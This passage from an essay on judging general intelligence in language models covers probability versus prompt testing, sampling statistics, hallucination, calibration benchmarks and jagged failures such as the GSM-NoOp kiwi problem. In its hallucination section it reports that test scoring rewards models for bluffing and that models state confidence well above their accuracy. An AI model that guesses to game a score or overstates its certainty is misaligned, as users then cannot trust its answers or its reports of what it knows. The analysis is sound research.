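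Language models may show something similar with the word "thinks". Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models 192 versions of a story in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. In half of the versions, the first character sees the move. The model then completes a sentence such as "X thinks the book is in the ..." or "X goes to get the book from the ...". Using "thinks" improved the models' answers when the character had missed the move but worsened them when the character had seen it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain that people tend to write "thinks" when a belief is false, so the word itself makes a model more likely to name the place where the object used to be.

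They add that this doesn't rule out real reasoning about beliefs. That is true, but it doesn't establish such reasoning either. With modular addition, researchers could identify the general method inside the network. Where nobody can do that, interference with an ability and a shallow habit with no underlying ability both remain plausible explanations.

### Reading the probabilities instead of asking

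Asking a model a question is itself a demand. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much difference it makes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. There are therefore two ways to find out whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". A researcher can ask it which is better English, or can leave out the question and check whether

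$$\log P(s_{\text{good}})>\log P(s_{\text{bad}})$$

where $s_{\text{good}}$ is the correct sentence and $s_{\text{bad}}$ the faulty one. To pass by the first route, a model must have picked up the rule and also be able to report on it.

Hu and Levy compared the two methods in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to:

- predict the last word of 384 simple sentences and of 222 items taken from news articles;
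- choose the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview;
- judge grammar in 735 pairs of sentences, once with each sentence alone and once with both together.

Hu and Levy tested models on each task by reading their probabilities directly and by asking three styles of question. Direct reading nearly always gave the best result. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the probabilities. Questions about grammar also worked better when the model was shown both sentences. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such questions correctly cannot establish that it lacks a rule of language. But their own small trial in Mandarin Chinese suggests that probabilities are not always the better measure, since direct reading scored about 60% on paired sentences and questioning about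 80%.

Those models are now old, and later experiments have given different results. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on 1,048 pairs of sentences. Measuring probabilities gave better results than asking questions in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but worse results in larger ones. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

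*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, October 2026) tested 17 models on how emphasis changes whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type. Scores based on the models' probabilities were above chance for every model, and for the small models they were higher than scores based on questions. But the three best results all came from asking the model to choose between the two sentences, and the highest was 95.3%. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the step from "some" to "not all", and also found lower accuracy with probabilities than with questions in nearly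 all conditions.

Hu and Levy are still right that failure by one method is not decisive when another method is available. They also suggested that the probabilities represent a model's competence and its answers only its performance, but this looks less convincing now that the answers can be better than the probabilities. Pasternak compares the methods to production and comprehension in people, neither of which is the "true" ability.

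Whether a model can give the right answer also matters in practice to a claim of general intelligence. If its probabilities favour that answer but no question can get the model to give it, the pupil who asks about 91 gains nothing. Outsiders often cannot check the probabilities either. Two days before the conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI withdrew the access they would have needed to repeat the work on one of its newer models.

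### The checks, in order

Someone who has found a bad output can go through five checks, starting with the easiest, and record at each one exactly what had to change before the right answer appeared.

1. Reword the question. "Is 91 prime?" can become "Does any whole number between 1 and 91 divide it?" If the answer changes, the first wording was part of the problem. The new wording must not contain the solution, as "Isn't 91 seven times 13?" does. Successes need the same treatment. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories about false beliefs, but Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories and its results fell sharply.

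2. Change the format. A tester can offer two answers side by side instead of asking for a yes or no, or write a word with spaces between its letters so that each letter is likely to get its own token. With multiple-choice questions the tester should also swap the order of the options, as Hu and Levy, Song and colleagues and Pasternak all did, because some models favour a position whatever stands in it.

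3. Allow working and tools. The system can write out its steps, run code or search a database. This often helps a great deal, but it changes what is on trial. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a bare model from a model inside a harness, the software that decides what it sees, remembers and may do. They mention models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until explicit steps for reasoning and verification produced reasonable play. If a legal assistant stops inventing cases once it can search a law library, the whole system can cite cases correctly. The model alone perhaps still cannot.

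4. Sample repeatedly. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Ten attempts show whether the failure was typical or a fluke.

5. Fine-tune, which means training the model further on examples of the task. This comes last because it alters the system. If a few dozen examples are enough, and the improvement carries over to problems unlike them, much of the ability was probably there already. If the model needs thousands and improves only on close copies, the training has more likely taught it something new. The title of *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) names the difficulty: an ability that someone can induce in a model need not have been there before.

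Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for the ability there, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to find out whether something other than incompetence caused a failure. But a researcher may be able to extract the right answer from a network's internal activity even though the network doesn't use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments might do it, but the pond does not represent the word. The evidence is much stronger when researchers change the internal activity and the output changes as they predicted.

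### What ten tries can show

Repeated sampling is easy to misread, and a little arithmetic shows why. If a system succeeds on each try with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Getting at least one right answer in ten tries is weak evidence of ability when a question has few possible answers. A system that is right 30% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of being right at least once in ten tries. If the question has four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time and has a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, which is only three percentage points lower. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether 91 is prime, flipping a coin ten times gives at least one right answer 99.9% of the time.

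So chance has to come off first. Suppose the system knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses among the options on the others. With a guessing rate of $g$, its success rate is $p=k+(1-k)g$, and therefore

$$k=\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

With $p$ = 0.30 and $g$ = 0.25, $k$ is about 0.067. The system does as well as one that knows one answer in 15 and guesses the other 14. An advantage this small could be luck unless the sample is large. A tester needs roughly 480 tries to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 25% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

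The same 30% success rate is much stronger evidence of ability when guessing is hopeless. Nobody guesses the name and date of a relevant court case by luck, so a system that gives a correct one in three tries out of ten has some ability to find cases. A lawyer can use that ability only if she can tell the correct citations from the wrong ones. If answers are easy to check, as with a proposed factor of 91, a system with a low success rate can still be capable if it gets many tries. The seven wrong answers are still a problem when checking is as hard as the task itself.

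The formula also assumes that the system has a 30% chance of getting each question right. But a system can average 30% on a test by always getting three questions in ten right and always getting the other seven wrong, in which case ten tries per question would still leave its score at 30%. A tester who wants to know what the system could have done should therefore record the results for each question separately.

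### Can enough help excuse any failure?

A sceptic can object that this makes a claim of competence impossible to refute. When a system fails, its defender can reword the question, then add tools, then examples, then more training, and credit any eventual success to a hidden ability. With enough help, even a system that lacked the ability could pass the test.

According to Hu and Levy, the linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and that extra time and resources, which can help people recover from a slip, are of no use to a model. Taken literally, this no longer fits the evidence, since the same model can succeed where it had failed by writing a longer chain of thought. Katzir's view is more defensible for a single step, where the network and the preceding text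 do fix the probabilities of the next token. But people judge a chatbot by its whole answer, which depends partly on how much working it does beforehand.

The better response is to limit when performance limits can excuse a failure. Millière and Buckner point out that a claim about performance limits needs independent evidence, since otherwise a theorist can make one whenever a favoured theory fails. They add that researchers rarely supply such evidence even for people, and that many cognitive scientists doubt that competence and performance are as far apart as Chomsky's followers suppose. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), we may still credit a system with an ability after a failure if some plausible alternative explains the failure better than the lack of that ability does.

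On Millière and Rathkopf's account of task demands, an obstacle excuses a mistake only if it actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. Having to answer in a rigid format can meet both conditions. But having to name a real case cannot excuse a model for inventing one, because naming real cases was the task.

An honest excuse for a system's mistakes should also lead to predictions that could turn out false. Pasternak suspected that testing models by their probabilities worked badly for emphasis because models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted. If so, stranger markings should lower accuracy more when models are tested by probabilities than when they are asked questions. He replaced the usual markings with random strings of symbols. Accuracy generally fell under both methods, but it fell further with probabilities, and the number of cases in which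 questions did significantly better rose from five to twelve. If accuracy had fallen equally under both methods, the excuse would have lost most of its support.

The defender should also offer the same help to something that lacks the ability. If a random guesser succeeds just as often with ten tries, or a person with no legal training can find the right case with the same search tool, most of the success comes from the help. People used for comparison should also get equivalent help. Millière warns of the opposite double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect scores from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

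How much help a system may receive depends on the definition of general intelligence. A system that is accurate only with a search engine still fails Hendrycks and colleagues' item on invented facts, and one that needs a person to reword every second question is hardly autonomous enough to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. The two sides should agree on how much help to allow before testing begins, because afterwards each will know which rules favour it.

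One demonstration under the agreed terms, with a success rate that chance cannot explain, refutes the claim that a system cannot do a task. Failures cannot prove the claim as conclusively, however many there are, because an untried prompt might work. But once the system has failed every check that both sides accepted, it is up to those who say it can do the task to find that prompt.

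## Judging invented facts

When a lawyer asks for a real case and a system invents one, the format of the question is not to blame. How much the invention counts against general intelligence still depends on its cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of that cause. Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his three co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

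Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent facts because some facts are almost impossible to learn from text and because the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Facts that training cannot supply

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training would lead to falsehoods even if every sentence in the text were true. They imagine using the model to sort statements, labeling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold and false otherwise. A model that hardly ever generated falsehoods would be a good sorter. But a stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so no good sorter exists for birthdays that are missing from the training text. A model that imitates text will therefore get those birthdays wrong.

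In *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, state the result as

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it mislabels as a sorter, when half of them are true and half false.
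- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of false ones. For birthdays this is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model's own outputs fall above the threshold and how often the training text does. Training tends to make it small.

A sorter that can do no better than chance mislabels half of the statements. When the other two terms are near zero, this means almost all of the model's statements on that subject will be false.

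To estimate how many facts a model could not have learned, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. The probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, perhaps in a single obituary, then about 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for will probably be ones it has never seen. They therefore expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the text.

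This applies only to a model that imitates its training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent facts. Developers also train their models further before releasing them, partly to reduce how often they invent facts.

The explanation also fits the invented court case less well than the birthday. Kalai and colleagues point out that people usually mention a publication many times, so few references should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Later judgments also cite leading court cases repeatedly. A model that invents such a case has probably failed to retain something its training text repeated, which is a limit on its ability.

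### Why a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 50% sure of an answer can then expect

$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5$$

points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Guessing pays even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth

$$0.5\times 1-0.5\times 3=-1$$

and abstaining wins by a full point. In general, with confidence $p$ and a penalty of $L$, a guess is worth $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only when

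$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

So a penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave very little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on such tests, so they end up favouring versions that bluff. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but people also learn outside school that it can be better to admit ignorance.

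Three of the four co-authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and developers have an interest in blaming the tests. But they have published experiments that anyone can repeat. In one, they gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
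|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raises its rate of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, about the same as o4-mini's. This rise does not show a loss of ability, because the instruction to guess does not reduce the model's knowledge.

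The table also contains some evidence that GPT-5-mini can distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it isn't. When it could abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When it was told to guess, the share of the test it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If its earlier answers stayed roughly the same, it was right on only about one in eleven of the questions it had previously skipped.

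### What incentives do not explain

Scoring does not seem to be the whole explanation, because announcing a penalty for errors did not cure the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models then but are no longer the newest. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although its instructions made clear that it should answer only if it was more than 75% sure.

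A defender can reply that the models had learned to bluff in training and that one sentence in a prompt could not undo the habit. That may be true, but it describes the defect rather than excusing it. A lawyer who bluffs out of habit after being told the penalty for a mistake has poor judgement, even if her teachers rewarded bluffing.

The same experiment also produced stronger evidence for the defence. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted the question as unanswered if they did not. When the models were not told about the scoring, this check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. Much of the information needed to catch an invented answer was therefore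 available from the model itself, as it was with the three different birthdays. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it reduces the number of right answers.

### Current rates

Figures for "the hallucination rate" of a model mean little without the denominator. One of the most widely cited tests is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the test began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. Models get no search engine or other tools, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is

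$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of questions the model declined. Right answers do not appear. The rate therefore tells us how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, and a rate of 81% does not mean that 81% of its answers are false.

By this measure, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. In December 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for another Google model.

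Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of the three figures give the third, so the results can be restated as shares of all questions, as the table does for five models, with rounding. The last two rows come from the new version, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

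| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (spring 2026) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about the same number of right answers, but GPT-5.5 gave far more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but its rate is still about 69% because it rarely declines to answer. It gives more right answers than Carbon, but also over four times as many wrong ones.

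A low rate alone is not much of an achievement, since a system that declines every question scores 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. This model, which is tiny by current standards at about a billion parameters, declined or got partly right nearly every question it could not answer correctly. Even Gemini 4 Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its 4% rate would have put it among the top three on net score.

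The rate of invented facts reflects how readily a system guesses as much as how little it knows. When judging general intelligence, it is more useful to compare how much a system knows with how well it chooses which questions to answer. Carbon does well on both, which is at least evidence that frequent invention is not inherent to language models.

### The argument that people err too

Chen and colleagues, who argue that AGI has arrived, have a shorter answer to the invented court case. In a passage that Elisa Freschi quotes in a comment at Daily Nous, they say that hallucination is becoming rarer and "does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", because people also have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them confidently. Johnson, describing their argument, adds that people make important contributions despite these failings. Like Turing's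 plea for fair play, this argument defeats the demand that an intelligent machine never be wrong.

Xu (2025) gives the comparison a theoretical basis in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He argues that any system that applies its experience to new situations will sometimes be wrong, since the future need not resemble the past. A system that avoided all such errors by answering only from memory would be of little use, because it could not work out 1 × 2 from the facts that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. Xu separates these errors of generalisation, which he thinks inevitable, from false memories, which more training can in principle correct. His human example of the latter is the Mandela effect, named after the false memory, shared by many people, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

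But Xu's argument hardly applies to the court case. A system cannot generalise from other cases to the name of a real one, however sound its reasoning, so it should say when it doesn't know the name. Xu himself accepts that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

A critic can also accept that people make mistakes and still hold that a mind must keep track of what it knows. Examples of false memories don't refute this, because people who sometimes misremember can still be generally good at telling what they know. To refute it, Chen and colleagues would have to show that people are generally poor at this, or that a mind doesn't need the ability.

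Another Daily Nous commenter, nikolasdi, replies, roughly, that a philosophy professor who answers specific questions can say more or less where her knowledge runs out, and that her warnings would probably match the number and seriousness of her errors. The commenter claims that with a language model this is "completely unpredictable".

David Duffy, replying to Freschi in the same discussion, disagrees. He compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients may fill gaps with invented memories. He doesn't think such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to treating self-knowledge as a strict requirement, but a weaker defence of a particular system. We credit these patients with general intelligence because of everything else they can do, and we still wouldn't let them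 prepare a list of precedents unchecked.

Freschi objects that the word "hallucination" hides how different the machine's errors are from ours, which matters even if the two err equally often. The professor raises a separate issue, whether models can indicate where their knowledge ends, and researchers can measure that.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, just as it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested the calibration of 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of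 a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability that it was right. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

$$(p-y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guessed every answer and always claimed to be 25% sure would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

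Claude Opus 4.6, the best of these models, was right more often when it gave higher probabilities, so its errors were not completely unpredictable from what it said. Flash-Lite's errors were almost unpredictable in this way, since its stated confidence was usually either near 25% or above 80%, and the high figures were often unjustified.

These scores don't show that the best models know their limits as well as the volunteer did, because the Brier score also rewards being right, and the volunteer was right less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Had it claimed 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by about 28%. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, so varying it halved the score. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling good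 answers from bad ones.

That favours the professor only slightly. It rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The better models also lost points because they were underconfident. On questions such as those about kiosks, they gave 25% confidence but were right far more often.

Other recent results are worse for the models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026) tested weaker models on a hard exam with ten options per question, and they got only 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities they gave to their answers.

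*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the sceptical explanation that a model's statement of confidence is just more generated text. On this view, the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. This fits the weak models well but fits Claude Opus 4.6 badly, unless confidence learned by imitating people can somehow track the model's own errors on new questions.

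There is also evidence that models contain better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside several models that gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right. This pattern is almost unrelated to the one behind the models' stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the internal estimate, calibration improved four- to sevenfold.

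Although this looks like a competence that the models fail to show in their performance, the researchers themselves supplied the link between the signal and its use. Having a signal without using it is less than knowing one's limits.

Even accurate confidence helps only if it affects what a system does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it generates. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it would still give the lawyer a list of invented cases, each marked with 0% confidence.

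How to judge the lawyer's invented case therefore depends on how the system answers when she asks again. If it names a different case, or admits to being unsure when told that mistakes will be penalised, it has shown poor judgement about when to answer but some grasp of what it knows. If it keeps naming the same non-existent case and claims to be 95% sure, neither the way tests are scored nor the fact that people also make mistakes excuses the error. If it does this often, across many subjects, the critic has real evidence against general intelligence under any definition that requires a system to know the limits of its knowledge.

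## Judging mistakes that people would not make

When a system invents a court case, its defenders can reply that people also misremember things and bluff. They can't make that reply when a system solves olympiad problems and then miscounts the apples in a bowl. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for success on hard tasks combined with failure on tasks that people find easy. Turing's plea for fair play doesn't cover jaggedness, because the mathematicians he had in mind don't make mistakes of this kind.

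### A flaw that anyone can find

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on a Google podcast in August 2025 that current systems have "jagged intelligence", according to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*. His example was his own company's Gemini, which had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could still make mistakes in high-school mathematics or fail at simple games. He thought it should not be so easy for "the average person to just find a trivial flaw". In other remarks, made after OpenAI described its model GPT-5 as PhD-level, Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that simple mistakes in counting and school mathematics "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system".

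The two remarks set different standards. If an AGI by definition cannot make simple mistakes, one miscount disqualifies a system, and the same standard would disqualify every person who has ever miscounted. If simple mistakes should only be hard to find, the test is how often the system fails on ordinary questions. If it fails on 1% of them, someone who asks 100 questions has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in a million, that chance is 0.01%. But if the public asks it 100 million questions, it will still give about 100 absurd answers, and people will share the funniest. A ridiculous answer that circulates online is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate, while one that an ordinary user finds in an afternoon is much better evidence. The version of Hassabis's demand worth defending is that ordinary users should not find such mistakes that easily.

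He has repeated the demand since. At Davos in January 2026, he called today's systems "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In February he named consistency as one of three gaps, alongside continuous learning and long-term planning, according to the blog post *Demis Hassabis Is Right About AGI Gaps* (2026). By May he was telling Axios that he expected AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029 (*DeepMind CEO*), so he evidently thinks developers can close the gaps within a few years.

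### One skill as a guide to another

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more generally that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI. An employer who hires a tax accountant doesn't check whether she can add up receipts, but would have to check this with an AI system, because its success at the harder task is a poor guide to the easier one. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

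The critic can now argue that abilities support one another in a general intelligence, and that a silly mistake reveals a system in which they don't. This argument doesn't require adding up receipts to be an important part of intelligence. Mitchell concludes, more cautiously, that whatever internal models of the world these systems have are not like ours, and she grants that the systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains. Someone could accept all of that and still call a system generally intelligent.

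Her main experimental example comes from Apple and concerns models from 2024.

### Oliver's kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 different ways, which gave 5,000 problems. They made another set, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to work out how many kiwis he has.

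Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. For some of the models, the table gives the share of problems each got right.

| Model | Without the extra clause | With the extra clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
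| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Even o1-preview, whose accuracy fell the least of these five models, made about three times as many mistakes when the extra clause was included. The models might have misunderstood what kind of problem they had, so Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some of them eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no extra clause. This made no real difference for the models they highlight. A few weaker models did improve a lot, and nobody has fully explained why.

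Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Part of their case has weakened. They also reported that scores fell when only the names and numbers changed, which a pupil who understood the method would hardly notice. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that comparison with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, where the drops in the table range from 15 to 63 percentage points and don't depend on fine statistical judgements.

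Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores for people on the problems with irrelevant clauses, so it is an assumption that people would not make the same mistakes. That is very plausible for the kiwi problem, but less so for one in which a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items and got $39. I suspect plenty of people would too, since exam questions rarely mention a donation for no reason.

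### Where the kiwi mistake happens

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside a network. Apple had not released its distracting problems, so they wrote new ones and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers of processing. They also wrote a harmless version of each problem that mentions the same extra number in a neutral description.

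Qu and Gomes took pairs of problems in which the model solved the harmless version but failed the distracting one. One layer at a time, they copied the network's activity on the harmless text into its run on the distracting text. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it restored only about 10%. The damage therefore happens between those layers, where other experiments in the paper suggest the model determines which operations to carry out. When they doubled the output of 134 components there that tend to resist the distraction, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed. When they doubled a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere, it solved 19%.

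This looks like the mechanistic interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe, in which something disrupts a method that otherwise works. It counts against the view that the model has no method at all. But a fault in one stage can still be serious, because choosing the right operations is most of what a word problem tests. A pupil who did the arithmetic perfectly but subtracted every irrelevant number would get little credit.

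Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distracting material became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote more and got fewer answers right. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) similarly found that models with extra training in reasoning generally mentioned irrelevant visual details more often than the models they came from, including in their wrong answers.

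None of this evidence comes from the leading models of autumn 2026, so it doesn't show that the best current systems would get the kiwi problem wrong. But the Apple results show that a model can score 95% on a test and still lack something the test seemed to measure.

### Why a short test works on people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how a system can score highly on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a subject, yet we trust it to show whether a student understands the subject. They think this is reasonable because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways.

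A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose that people who get this wrong always do so in one of two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three short lines will do. The table shows how each group would answer three questions, along with a pattern of answers that no person would give.

| Interpretation | How many syllables are in the middle line? | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
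|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Seven | Yes | No |
| Eight in the middle | Eight | No | Yes |
| Any three short lines | Any number | Yes | Yes |
| Not found in people | Seven | Yes | Yes |

If only people take the test, the question about the middle line is enough, because everyone who says "seven" also gets the rest right. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a question, or the smallest set of questions that does the same job, a keystone. In symbols, $S$ is a keystone set if

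$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

- $f$ is an interpretation of the concept: a rule that classes every relevant definition or example as valid or invalid.
- $f^*$ is the correct interpretation.
- $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have.

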